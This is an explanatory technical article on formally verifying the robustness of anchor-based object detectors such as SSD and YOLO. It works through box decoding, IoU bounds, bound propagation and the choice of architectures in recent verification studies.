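# Robustness verification of anchor-based object detectors: SSD, the YOLO family, and the distance to deployed systems

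## How anchor-based detectors work and what verifying one means

An object detector locates and classifies the objects in an image, using a neural network followed by a short post-processing program. It outputs a list of upright rectangles, called boxes, each with a class label such as "dog" and a confidence score. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, robotics and surveillance among the uses of object detection.

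Robustness verification is the attempt to prove that a detector's boxes stay correct when the image changes slightly. The change may come from an attacker who picks the worst possible pixel values, or from ordinary causes such as a cloud crossing the sun. Work on verifying neural networks began with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* that an attacker on a classifier has essentially one aim, a wrong label, whereas a detector can go wrong in several ways. A detector also has more processing steps between the pixels and its output, and a proof has to cover all of them.

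### One image through the detector

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a network that makes all its predictions in one pass (YOLO is short for "you only look once"). Suppose its input is a colour photograph of one dog, 640 pixels on each side. With three colour values per pixel, the input consists of 1,228,800 numbers.

These numbers first enter the backbone, a stack of 53 layers that extracts image features, with edges and textures in the early layers and larger shapes in the later ones. Most of the layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. The backbone also shrinks the image by a factor of 32, to a grid of 20 by 20 positions that each hold a long list of feature values. The heads, the layers that turn features into predictions, work on this grid and on two finer ones of 40 by 40 and 80 by 80, which help with smaller objects. The three grids have 8,400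 positions in total.

Every grid position has three anchor boxes, which are fixed templates that the network learns to shift and resize. Redmon and Farhadi obtained their templates by clustering the boxes in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs with 80 object classes. This gave nine shapes, from 10 by 13 pixels to 373 by 326, and they assigned three to each grid. The heads output 85 numbers for each anchor box. Four are offsets, the raw values used to adjust the template, one is an objectness score, which rates whether the box holds any object, and 80 are class scores. In total, the network has 25,200 anchor boxes and outputs about 2.1 million numbers for a single image.

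Next, a fixed formula, nonlinear in the offsets, decodes each anchor box and its four offsets into box coordinates. Most of the 25,200 boxes lie on grass or sky and have scores near zero, and a confidence threshold removes them. Duplicates remain because several neighbouring anchor boxes usually produce detections of the dog. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. This sequence of comparisons and deletions is difficult to handle in a proof.

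SSD, the other detector family favoured by verification researchers, follows the same steps with different numbers. In *SSD*, Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) used 8,732 anchor boxes, which they call default boxes, for a 300 by 300 pixel image. Their post-processing drops boxes that score below 0.01, applies NMS within each class and keeps at most 200.

SSD and YOLOv3 are one-stage detectors, which predict all boxes and classes in a single pass. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies each region. Anchor boxes come from a two-stage detector, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which placed nine of them at every grid position, in three sizes and three proportions, to generate the proposals. A second network then examined the features inside each proposed region. Verifying a two-stage detector requires following the selection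 of regions in the middle of the computation as well as at the end, because a small change to the image can alter the second network's input.

Anchor-free detectors drop the templates and predict boxes directly from grid positions. Jocher and colleagues trace this approach through FCOS, a research model, to YOLOv8, and describe later versions that also omit NMS, although most detectors built on convolutions still use it. Ultralytics, the company that maintains YOLOv8 and YOLO26, calls YOLO26's grid positions "anchors" in its documentation, which can mislead readers. A 640-pixel image has 8,400 of these positions, each with one prediction and no template boxes.

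### When a detection counts as correct

A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one, the box that a human annotator drew, so correctness needs a measure of closeness. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − shared area)

The IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a prediction of the same size is 20 pixels too far right, the two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the prediction is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 80 × 80 = 6,400, the combined area grows to 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47.

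The customary threshold is 0.5, a lenient one that would accept the sideways slip and reject the diagonal one. Redmon and Farhadi recall that the makers of an early benchmark deliberately set it low to allow for sloppy annotation, and they cite a finding that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. The same error in pixels also lowers IoU much more for small objects. A sideways slip of 4 pixels leaves a 100-pixel box at 0.92 but takes a 10-pixel box down to 0.43. Szemenyei and Estivill-Castro (2019) met this problem with distant balls in *ROBO*, a detector for football-playing robots, and added the distance between box centres as a second measure. A result such as "robust at IoU 0.5" therefore allows a larger error in pixels for a runway that fills the frame than for one on the horizon.

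For images with a single object, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, call a detector's output correct when three conditions hold together:

- exactly one box remains after post-processing;
- its top class is the true class, with a class score at or above a threshold τ_class;
- its IoU with the true box is at or above a threshold τ_IoU.

With several objects, the number of boxes must equal the number of objects, and each object needs a box that meets the class and overlap conditions.

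Robustness asks for the same thing over a whole set of images. Write D for the detector, x₀ for the original image, g for its true box and label, and S for the set of altered images that count as permitted. The property is:

for every image x in S, the output D(x) is correct with respect to g.

One failing image in S refutes the property. The property is also local, covering only x₀ and its altered versions. A proof for one photograph of a dog does not carry over to the next photograph, so published results report how many images out of 50 or 100 were proved robust at a given perturbation size. Researchers usually draw those images from the ones the detector already gets right, since the property fails if the unaltered image breaks it. The counts therefore leave out the detector's ordinary mistakes.

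The property can be violated in four ways. An object can disappear, because its score falls below the threshold or because NMS deletes its box. A false object can appear, the label can change while the box stays in place, or the box can drift. Brückner and colleagues show drift on a photograph of a runway, where the predicted box overlaps the true box with an IoU of 0.89 on the original image and 0.11 on a perturbed version. The detector still outputs a runway, but in the wrong place, which could be worse than no box at all for an aircraft on approach.

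Elboher and colleagues classify failures slightly differently. Their "misdetection" is a true box that no predicted box overlaps sufficiently, so drift counts as a failure only when it lowers the IoU below the threshold. Their "misclassification" includes missed objects as well as wrong labels. "Overdetection" means a false box, but their experiments assume exactly one true box and one predicted box, which makes overdetection and misdetection the same condition. Proofs under this assumption therefore don't rule out a second, false box beside the correct one.

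### Permitted changes as sets of images

Everything now hangs on S. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses to make the detector fail. Elboher and colleagues assume a strong attacker, one who knows the network's inner workings and can query it without limit, but who may alter the image only slightly. The standard way to write this leaves every pixel value free to move on its own, up to a perturbation size ε:

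S_pixel = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

For the 640-pixel photograph, this is a box in 1,228,800 dimensions. A small ε excludes some attacks, such as a printed sticker in the scene, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

A benign perturbation arises without an attacker: different light, a smeared lens, a moving camera. Many such changes shift all the pixels together, and one parameter describes them. Brightness in its simplest form adds the same amount b to every pixel value:

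S_bright = { x₀ + b·(1, 1, …, 1) : |b| ≤ ε }

Contrast and motion blur have their own formulas, and each usually has a single strength parameter too. The set of perturbed images is then a line or curve through the space of images, whatever the resolution.

With brightness in this form and the same ε, S_bright is one diagonal of the box S_pixel, so a proof for the pixel set also covers the brightness set, but not the reverse. "Robust at ε = 0.1" is therefore a far stronger claim when pixels vary independently than when only brightness changes. For blur or contrast, ε measures a different quantity, so equal values of ε don't make results for different perturbations comparable.

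The source of a change does not determine the shape of its set. Sensor noise is benign, but it changes each pixel separately, so any noise of limited size belongs in S_pixel. An attacker with a lamp is confined to something like S_bright. A proof over S_bright covers the worst brightness in the range, however unlikely that value is under ordinary conditions.

### What a proof, a sample, an attack and an average establish

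A sound proof covers every image in S, including untested ones. A verifier is sound if it never labels an unsafe case safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. In practice, researchers set a time limit, so a run can end in "robust", "not robust" or no decision. An undecided case does not count for or against the detector. The proof applies to the network as the verifier represents it, and to the stated set and thresholds. If engineers remove a layer to make verification feasible, the proof applies to the altered network, not the original.

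A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee rests on random samples. If a share p of the permitted images caused failures, n independent random draws would all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability falls below 0.001 at about 6,900 draws. So if that many draws produce no failures, we can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand permitted images fails. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which is why sampling works for networks far too large for proof. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, found that a guarantee for classifiers that covers more than single images is similarly independent of input size.

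A guarantee based on random sampling holds only for the distribution that the researcher sampled from. An attacker can choose images outside that distribution and needs only one that causes a failure, even if such images are one in a million. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine sampling with proof. They estimate the range of the network's outputs under a distribution of perturbations, then formally verify NMS within that range. Brückner and colleagues call the resulting certificates unsound. Strictly speaking, they are right, because the proof about NMS doesn't cover outputs outside the estimated range. For random disturbances such as sensor noise, a bound on the failure rate may still be what an engineer needs.

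An attack algorithm searches S for an image that makes the detector fail. Finding one proves that the detector is not robust over S, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. The verification procedure of Elboher and colleagues tries an attack first and returns "unsafe" if it succeeds. If the attack fails, the procedure draws no conclusion and moves on to bounding methods. A stronger attack could later succeed where earlier ones failed, unless a sound proof has already established robustness.

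Average accuracy on altered images is the easiest evidence to gather and applies most widely. Researchers blur or darken a whole test set and measure the drop in mean average precision (mAP), a score that ranks a detector's boxes by confidence within each class and rewards correct boxes near the top of the ranking. This works on detectors of any size and over thousands of images, whereas a proof can take minutes per image. But the average doesn't show whether a detector is robust on any individual image. Imagine a test at ten brightness levels in which the detector fails on every photograph at exactly one level, which varies between photographs. Accuracy could be 90% at each level even though the detector isn't robust across all ten levels on any photograph. Redmon and Farhadi also object to mAP itself because it depends only on the rank order within each class, so two detectors can both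 get a perfect score even if a user would judge their outputs very differently.

### How a verifier bounds a network

No program can run a detector on every image in S. Bound propagation instead computes, layer by layer, limits on each neuron's output that hold for all images in S. If the limits on the final outputs exclude every failure, the property holds.

An example with two neurons is enough to show the method and its main difficulty. Let t be a brightness setting between −1 and 1. Both neurons use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero:

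A = max(0, t + 0.4)

B = max(0, t)

s = A − B + 0.3

Suppose the detection holds as long as the margin s stays above zero. The network is small enough that a hand calculation can show s always stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the property is true. The question is whether a verifier can prove it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. As t runs from −1 to 1, A lies between 0 and 1.4, and B between 0 and 1. Combining the lowest A with the highest B gives a lower bound on s of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is sound, since s never falls below −0.7, but it is too loose to prove anything. IBP does not track that both neurons depend on the same t, so it pairs A = 0, which requires a dark image (t at or below −0.4), with B = 1, which requires the brightest one.

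Linear bound propagation preserves part of that link by bounding each neuron with straight lines in t rather than with fixed numbers. CROWN and DeepPoly are well-known versions. A ReLU has a bend at zero, so the verifier substitutes a relaxation, a pair of lines that enclose the bent curve. The upper line joins the curve's two end points. For the lower line there is a choice between zero and the neuron's input, and a common rule, which Brückner and colleagues extend to the leaky variant of ReLU in YOLOv3, picks whichever wastes less area. For the example this gives

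A ≥ t + 0.4

B ≤ 0.5t + 0.5

and therefore s ≥ (t + 0.4) − (0.5t + 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.5t + 0.2. At t = −1 the right-hand side is −0.3. That is better than −0.7 and still below zero, so the answer remains "unknown".

Branch and bound handles what is left by splitting the problem. Neuron B bends at t = 0, so the verifier treats darker and brighter images separately. In the darker half, B is exactly 0 and A is at least 0, so s ≥ 0.3. In the brighter half, neither neuron bends: A = t + 0.4 and B = t, so the t's cancel and s is exactly 0.7. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof. IBP would need a second split, at t = 0.5, because in the brighter half it still treats A and B as unrelated and gets a lower bound of 0.4 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.3.

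So a verifier can spend its time on tighter bounds or on more branches, and much of its speed depends on the balance. Each neuron whose sign is undecided may double the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and a detector has a great many neurons. How a verifier branches also depends on the shape of S. In the example, splitting on neuron B was the same as cutting the brightness range in two, and for a set with one parameter a verifier can keep cutting that range into shorter pieces. A pixel set of the dog photograph has 1,228,800 directions to cut along, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

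## Which detectors have been studied, and why YOLO and SSD recur

Formal proofs about anchor-based detectors cover very few architectures. Brückner and colleagues verified an SSD, a simplified YOLOv2-tiny and two YOLOv3-tiny models ("tiny" means a smaller version of a network). They took the YOLOv2 model from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still list a simplified YOLO among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Elboher and colleagues verified only small networks that they trained themselves, based on a design by Cohen and colleagues that is neither SSD nor YOLO.

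Other studies offer weaker guarantees or none. Liu and colleagues gave statistical guarantees for eight large YOLO models. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD to be less sensitive to changes in the image and measured its accuracy under attack, but did not certify its robustness.

| Architecture | Formally verified | Statistical or wrapper guarantee | Tested only by attack or corruption |
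|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brückner and colleagues | – | Lébé and colleagues |
| YOLOv2 | Brückner and colleagues (simplified tiny model) | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | Brückner and colleagues (tiny models) | – | – |
| YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, anchor-based | – | – | – |
| RetinaNet | – | – | – |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | attacks cited by Elboher and colleagues |
| Small custom networks | Elboher and colleagues | – | – |
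| Anchor-free YOLO (v3u, v5u, v8, 11) | – | Liu and colleagues | – |

A dash means that no study named here falls in that cell, though others may. Studies of attacks are especially common. Elboher and colleagues cite printed patches and camouflage that fool Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD, but don't distinguish between YOLO versions.

### The "u" in yolov3u and yolov5xu

Half of the models that Liu and colleagues tested are named after anchor-based detectors (yolov3u, yolov3-sppu, yolov5mu and yolov5xu). According to Ultralytics' documentation page *YOLOv3 and YOLOv3u*, the "u" marks a model that keeps the YOLOv3 backbone but has the anchor-free head of YOLOv8. Ultralytics describes YOLOv5u in the same way and lists yolov5mu and yolov5xu among its weights. The other four models are versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO11, which never had anchor boxes. The large "YOLOv3" and "YOLOv5" results were therefore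 not obtained on anchor-based detectors.

One passage in the study suggests instead that the models are anchor-based. To estimate how many samples a rival method would need, Liu and colleagues count 25,200 boxes per image, three for each grid position. They don't explain the figure, which matches the anchor-based layout; a "u" head makes one prediction per position, or 8,400 in all. But the model names and the software they cite both suggest that the models are anchor-free, because Ultralytics' main package ships only the "u" editions of these two versions. The anchor-based originals remain in two separate repositories, according to the company's *YOLO Architecture Explained*.

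The error, if it is one, matters little. With 8,400 boxes, the same formula shows that the rival method needs about 3.9 million samples instead of 11.6 million, still about a hundred times the 37,000 that Liu and colleagues draw for each object. Their guarantee also doesn't depend on the number of boxes.

The difference between the heads matters more for a formal verifier. An anchor-based head outputs four offsets per box. The "u" head outputs 16 numbers for each of the four box coordinates, uses a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of 16 fixed values. With 80 classes, it outputs 4 × 16 + 80 = 144 numbers per position. Bounds worked out for anchor-box decoding don't cover this averaging step. A sampling method only needs to run the network, so it could be applied to an anchor-based YOLOv5 without much change, but we can't infer from the published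 figures how such a model would score.

### Why region proposals obstruct a proof

A one-stage detector predicts the same number of raw boxes for every image of a given size, however many objects the image contains. A verifier can therefore compute bounds on any one of these boxes over the whole set of permitted images. The number of boxes varies only after post-processing, which removes most of them.

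Faster R-CNN makes this kind of selection halfway through. The first stage scores and decodes its anchor boxes, removes overlapping ones with NMS, and passes on a few hundred proposals. Region-of-interest (RoI) pooling then crops each proposal from the feature grid and shrinks it to a fixed size for the second network.

If the score bounds leave the survival of ten proposals undecided, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of proposals could reach the second network. Because that network handles each proposal separately, a verifier could bound every proposal that might survive instead of listing the sets, but it would then pass many surplus boxes to the final NMS.

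The cropping causes a different problem. The original RoI pooling rounds the edges of a proposal to whole cells of the feature grid. If a cell is 16 pixels wide, a left edge at pixel 167.9 rounds to cell 10 and one at 168.1 rounds to cell 11. A shift of 0.2 pixels therefore moves that edge of the crop by 16 pixels and abruptly changes the input to the second network. A sound verifier has to allow for both crops, or for 2⁴ = 16 crops if all four edges are uncertain in this way. Later designs interpolate between cells instead of rounding, which removes the jumps. But the interpolation weights still depend on the proposal's position, so the verifier must bound products of two uncertain quantities.

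A proof for a two-stage detector may still be possible, but it would take extra work beyond handling the difficulties that one-stage detectors also have.

### Reasons that researchers give

Lébé and colleagues explain their choice of SSD in the most detail. They wanted to limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the detector can amplify a change in its input, so they looked for an architecture whose operations they could constrain one by one. They excluded transformers because constraining self-attention is still an open problem. They also judged region proposals and RoI pooling harder to control, which fits the rounding example, since a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

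They made the same complaint about YOLO's newer building blocks, which split the features into several paths and join them again. They therefore chose SSD, which they say researchers commonly use to evaluate adversarial robustness. They evidently did not choose it for its anchor boxes, since they also did some work on FCOS, which has none.

Brückner and colleagues call SSD and YOLO "foundational" and add that newer YOLO versions contain attention layers or anchor-free heads, which remain very difficult for current verifiers. Their choice therefore rests on feasibility as well as importance. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the team that proposed the YOLO benchmark for VNN-COMP argues that even a simplified YOLO involves what is special about detection, such as multiple outputs and reasoning about where boxes lie.

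Papers also cite popularity and speed, but these reasons would justify studying a two-stage detector just as well as YOLO or SSD. Liu and colleagues say they tested widely used networks, but they list Fast R-CNN, the two-stage predecessor of Faster R-CNN, alongside YOLO and SSD as widely deployed. Elboher and colleagues credit Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD with high accuracy and efficiency, but verify none of them.

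### Other likely reasons

SSD and YOLO probably recur partly because their layers are simple. Most verifiers are designed for ReLU, which they can represent exactly once the sign of its input is known. The SSD and the simplified YOLOv2 that Brückner and colleagues verified use ReLU, and the leaky ReLU in YOLOv3 has the same property.

The same is not true of recent models. Ultralytics builds the models in its current package, including the "u" editions, from blocks that use SiLU, a smooth curve. Splitting a SiLU neuron at zero reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. SiLU makes verification harder but doesn't prevent it, because the α,β-CROWN verifier, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, supports such curves, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues. Simple layers explain why researchers verify old detectors rather than new ones, but not why they prefer YOLO and SSD to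 others of the same age, since Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet also consist largely of convolutions and ReLU.

Researchers also study YOLO because it comes in tiny editions. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a full-size YOLO with 640-pixel input may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. YOLOv3-tiny belongs to the same well-known family but has only 8.7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

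Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. The runway detector of Elboher and colleagues has 16.9 million parameters, nearly twice as many as YOLOv3-tiny, but it has only five layers and is a much simpler network. Ultralytics lists only 2.4 million parameters for YOLO26n, the smallest edition of its latest detector, but YOLO26n is not an easier target, because it has 120 layers, some of which use attention.

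Free code and weights matter mainly for sampling and attacks. Ultralytics offers trained YOLOv5u models in five sizes that anyone can download, and Liu and colleagues tested the company's models without modifying them. Brückner and colleagues trained their own SSD and YOLOv3 models after replacing some layers. Lébé and colleagues couldn't start from existing weights because of their constraints on the backbone, so the benefit of an open model was a published design they could modify. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN also have public code and weights.

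Ultralytics recommends YOLOv5u for real-time systems, and a proof about a detector used in such systems has practical value. A fast detector also shortens sampling. Redmon and Farhadi reported 51 milliseconds per image for YOLOv3 and 198 for RetinaNet at nearly the same accuracy. At those speeds, processing 37,000 samples one at a time would take about half an hour with YOLOv3 and two hours with RetinaNet. Modern hardware is far faster, but the roughly fourfold difference still matters when a study covers hundreds of objects. Formal verification benefits less directly, since it spends its time on bounding and branching.

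Shared test material may explain more than any of these. Brückner and colleagues reused the competition's YOLOv2 network, and Lébé and colleagues ran published attacks on an architecture that earlier defence studies had used. Researchers need existing results to compare a new method with, so each published result gives the next group more reason to use the same model.

Studies also tend to reuse the same datasets. Elboher et al., Brückner et al., Liu et al. and Lébé et al. all ran at least one experiment on LARD, a collection of runway images. Each LARD image that Brückner et al. tested shows a single runway, which suits methods that can handle only one object.

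The competition's rules also give anyone who wants to include a detector a strong incentive to shrink it first. Ladner and colleagues report a total limit of six hours for all the problems in a benchmark, which allows 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each.

### RetinaNet as a test of these reasons

No study in the table verifies RetinaNet (Lin et al., 2017), although it meets most of the conditions described so far. It is one-stage and anchor-based, uses convolutions with ReLU, and outputs a fixed number of boxes. Its usual backbone is a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, and Ladner and colleagues list ResNet classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers among the competition's benchmarks.

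RetinaNet's heads are one likely reason. RetinaNet makes predictions on five grids, with nine anchor boxes at every position. For an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the resolution of the larger models that Brückner and colleagues verified, the grids have 16² + 8² + 4² + 2² + 1² = 341 positions and therefore 3,069 anchor boxes. A standard YOLOv3-tiny has 240 at that size. Before each prediction, RetinaNet also runs two stacks of four convolutional layers, one for classes and one for boxes, with 256 filters per layer. That adds 341 × 256 × 8, or about 700,000, ReLU neurons in the heads alone. All of YOLOv3-tiny has about 560,000 neurons whose activation function bends at zero. Many of RetinaNet's neurons would keep the same sign over a small set of images and add little work for the verifier, but RetinaNet has many more that could need splitting, and its backbone is also deeper.

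RetinaNet also has no widely known tiny edition and does not appear in VNN-COMP, so a group that chose it would have to shrink the network, train it and build the comparison from scratch. This explanation is an inference, because none of the researchers discusses RetinaNet's omission. Testing it would take fairly little effort. If it is right, a RetinaNet with a short backbone and narrow heads should be about as hard to verify as the SSD that Brückner and colleagues have already handled. If it proved much harder, the cause would have to be something in the architecture other than size.

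## Bounding the predicted box and its overlap with the true one

Bound propagation through an SSD or YOLO network gives the verifier a range for every raw output, including the four offsets of each anchor box. The verifier must then propagate those four ranges through the decoding formula and then the IoU formula. If the bounds computed in these steps are too loose, the proof can fail even when the bounds on the raw outputs are tight enough to support it.

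### From offsets to box edges

Brückner and colleagues list the decoding formulas of the three detectors they verified. The table shows the horizontal formulas, and the vertical ones have the same form. Here o_x and o_w are the offsets for centre and width, p_x and p_w are the anchor box's position and width, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Centre | Width |
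|---|---|---|
| SSD | p_x + v₁ · o_x · p_w | p_w · exp(v₂ · o_w) |
| YOLOv2 | (σ(o_x) + p_x) · s | p_w · exp(o_w) · s |
| YOLOv3, Ultralytics form | (2σ(o_x) − 0.5 + p_x) · s | (2σ(o_w))² · p_w · s |

In the SSD formulas, v₁ and v₂ are constants, usually 0.1 and 0.2. In the YOLO formulas, positions and widths are in units of grid cells, and s is the cell size in pixels. In YOLOv3, s differs from grid to grid.

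Multiplying by p_w, s or v₁ only rescales a value, because these numbers are known in advance. SSD's centre is therefore an affine function of its offset, which is easy for a verifier to bound. The difficult parts are the exponentials in the box sizes of SSD and YOLOv2, the sigmoids in the centres of both YOLO versions, and the squared sigmoids in the box sizes of YOLOv3.

Redmon and Farhadi's original YOLOv3 used a different formula. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks against NMS, gives the centre as the cell's position plus a single sigmoid, as in YOLOv2. Under that rule, the centre gets close to the edge of its cell only when the offset is very large. The Ultralytics form stretches the sigmoid so that the centre can lie up to half a cell outside its cell. It also replaces the unbounded exponential with a square that stays below 4, which limits how much loose offset bounds can widen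 the box. If the upper bound on o_w rises from 1 to 3, the largest possible width grows more than sevenfold in YOLOv2 but only 1.7-fold in the Ultralytics form.

A verifier that works with linear bounds needs a relaxation for each of these curves. For an exponential between −0.5 and 0.5, the line joining the end points passes through 1.13 at zero, where the true value is 1, so the verifier would allow a box 13% wider than the detector can produce at that offset. Plain intervals do better here because all the curves are increasing, so the lowest and highest offsets give exactly the lowest and highest widths.

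Intervals lose information one step later, when the verifier converts centre and width into edges:

left = centre − width / 2

right = centre + width / 2

Suppose the offset bounds place the centre of a predicted box at 0.5 ± 0.02 and its side between 0.36 and 0.44 on both axes, as fractions of the image. The left edge then lies between 0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26 and 0.52 − 0.18 = 0.34, and the right edge between 0.66 and 0.74. Each range is exact on its own, but the edges depend on each other. The left edge reaches 0.34 only for the narrowest box at the rightmost centre, and that box has its right edge at 0.70. Treating the ranges as independent also admits a box from 0.34 to 0.66, whose width of 0.32 is below the minimum of 0.36.

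### Why IoU is awkward for a verifier

Let the true box in this example run from 0.3 to 0.7 on both axes, and let the required IoU be 0.7. In terms of edges, with an asterisk for the true box, the IoU is

shared width = max(0, min(right, right*) − max(left, left*))

shared height = max(0, min(bottom, bottom*) − max(top, top*))

I = shared width × shared height

A = (right − left) × (bottom − top)

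IoU = I / (A + A* − I)

Intersection over union (IoU) is computed from the predicted box's four edges using maxima, minima and products, and the same edges affect both the numerator and the denominator of the final division. According to *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), IoU is hard to bound because it has several inputs, is neither convex nor concave, and is not piecewise linear. The lack of piecewise linearity matters for branch and bound because a product or quotient, unlike a ReLU, stays curved after a split and still needs a relaxation.

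A robustness property can leave out the overlap. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a YOLO benchmark whose property is defined on the network's raw output. At least one box must keep predicting the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The verifier doesn't have to decode boxes or bound the IoU, but its proof doesn't guarantee any particular overlap with the true box.

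### Intervals for each operation

The simplest way to bound IoU is to apply IBP to each operation in turn. In the example, the predicted side comes out between 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 and 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, so the area A lies between 0.1024 and 0.2304. The shared side lies between 0.32 and 0.40, which puts I between 0.1024 and 0.16. The true box has an area of 0.16, so the combined area lies between 0.1024 + 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.1024 and 0.2304 + 0.16 − 0.1024 = 0.288. Division then gives

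lowest IoU = 0.1024 / 0.288 = 0.36

highest IoU = 0.16 / 0.1024 = 1.56

The upper bound is uninformative because an IoU above 1 is impossible. The lower bound is sound but far too low, because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest.

Cohen and colleagues used this calculation as their baseline. They tested it on a small runway detector that outputs the four box edges directly, and they used CROWN to bound those edges. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0004, the baseline certified an IoU of at least 0.5 for 25% of the boxes. Exact IoU bounds computed from the same edge ranges certified 97%, so the baseline's IoU calculation alone left 72% of the boxes unproved.

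### Exact bounds for independent edges

IBP IoU, the exact method of Cohen and colleagues, relies on how IoU changes when one edge of the predicted box moves. If the two boxes overlap and the predicted left edge is already to the left of the true one, moving it further left adds area outside the true box without changing the shared area, so IoU falls.

If the predicted left edge lies to the right of the true one, moving it further right reduces the shared area. It may also remove parts of the predicted box that lie above or below the true box, which on its own would raise IoU. The partial derivative, the rate at which IoU changes as only this edge moves, is always negative here, so the loss of shared area outweighs the gain.

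Moving an edge farther from its true position therefore lowers IoU, wherever the other edges are. To find the highest IoU, the verifier places each edge as close to its true position as its range allows. To find the lowest, it only has to try the two ends of each edge's range, which gives 2⁴ = 16 boxes. If the ranges of the left and right edges touch or overlap, the box could shrink to nothing and the lowest IoU is 0.

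The derivatives explain why the rule of 16 boxes works. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already used the rule, but it estimated the edge ranges from noisy copies of the image instead of using bound propagation.

In the example, the worst of the 16 boxes runs from 0.34 to 0.66 on both axes. It lies inside the true box, so its IoU is the ratio of the two areas, 0.32² / 0.4² = 0.64. This is below the required 0.7, so the case remains undecided.

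Cohen and colleagues call their bounds optimal, which is true if the box's four edges vary independently. That assumption suits their network, which outputs the edges directly. An anchor-based detector computes all four edges from a centre and a size, so they do not vary independently. The figure of 0.64 comes from a box with a side of 0.32, which the detector cannot produce because the decoded side is never below 0.36.

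### Keeping centre and size together

IoUCert, the method of Brückner and colleagues, removes such impossible boxes by running the decoding backwards. Because every decoding curve rises strictly, each centre and each size corresponds to exactly one offset. The four offset ranges can therefore be rewritten, without any loss, as limits on sums and differences of edges. Horizontally, these are

2 × lowest centre ≤ left + right ≤ 2 × highest centre

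lowest width ≤ right − left ≤ highest width

with a matching pair for top and bottom. The verifier now looks for the lowest and highest IoU among boxes that satisfy these limits. The exponentials and sigmoids affect only the numbers at either end, so they need no relaxation.

In the example, the limits are 0.96 ≤ left + right ≤ 1.04 and 0.36 ≤ right − left ≤ 0.44. On a plot of the left edge against the right, independent ranges fill an upright square, while the coupled limits fill a diamond inside it with half the area. For any ranges of centre and width, the coupled region fills at most half of the upright rectangle around it. When the horizontal and vertical directions are combined, at least three quarters of the space that independent edges allow consists of boxes the detector cannot produce.

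The rule of 16 boxes no longer works, because some of those boxes now violate the limits. Brückner and colleagues replace it with a longer list of candidates. For the horizontal direction, the list contains 13 pairs of left and right edges:

- the four corners of the diamond;
- eight points where a line bounding the diamond meets the position of a true edge;
- the pair of true edges itself.

The vertical direction also has 13 pairs, giving 13 × 13 = 169 candidate boxes. The verifier discards those that break a limit or have no valid shape, computes the IoU of the rest, and keeps the lowest and highest values.

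No box outside the list can give a higher or lower IoU than those on it. If a box is strictly inside the limits, moving one edge slightly towards its true position raises the IoU and moving it away lowers it, so the box can be neither the best nor the worst unless it already matches the true edges. On a border of the diamond, the left and right edges have to move together. Between two neighbouring points on the list, this movement either changes IoU in one direction only or leaves it unchanged, so checking the two points is enough. For instance, sliding a box that is wider than the true one sideways has no effect as long as it still spans the true box.

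Many of the candidates coincide because the example is symmetrical, which leaves five distinct pairs in each direction and therefore 25 boxes. The lowest IoU is 0.36² / 0.4² = 0.81, for a box inside the true one whose sides are both 0.36, the smallest permitted length. This exceeds 0.7, which completes the proof.

| How the verifier bounds IoU | Lowest | Highest | Proves IoU ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
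| Intervals for each operation | 0.36 | 1.56 | no |
| Independent edges | 0.64 | 1 | no |
| Coupled centre and size | 0.81 | 1 | yes |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, treating the edges as independent would also have been enough. Coupling them changes the outcome only for thresholds between 0.64 and 0.81.

Brückner and colleagues also describe their bounds as optimal, and again this is true relative to the inputs, which for IoUCert are a separate range for each offset. In a real detector, the offsets all depend on the same image, so a brighter image might move a box to the right and narrow it at the same time. Separate ranges leave out such links, so the true minimum in the example could be higher than 0.81.

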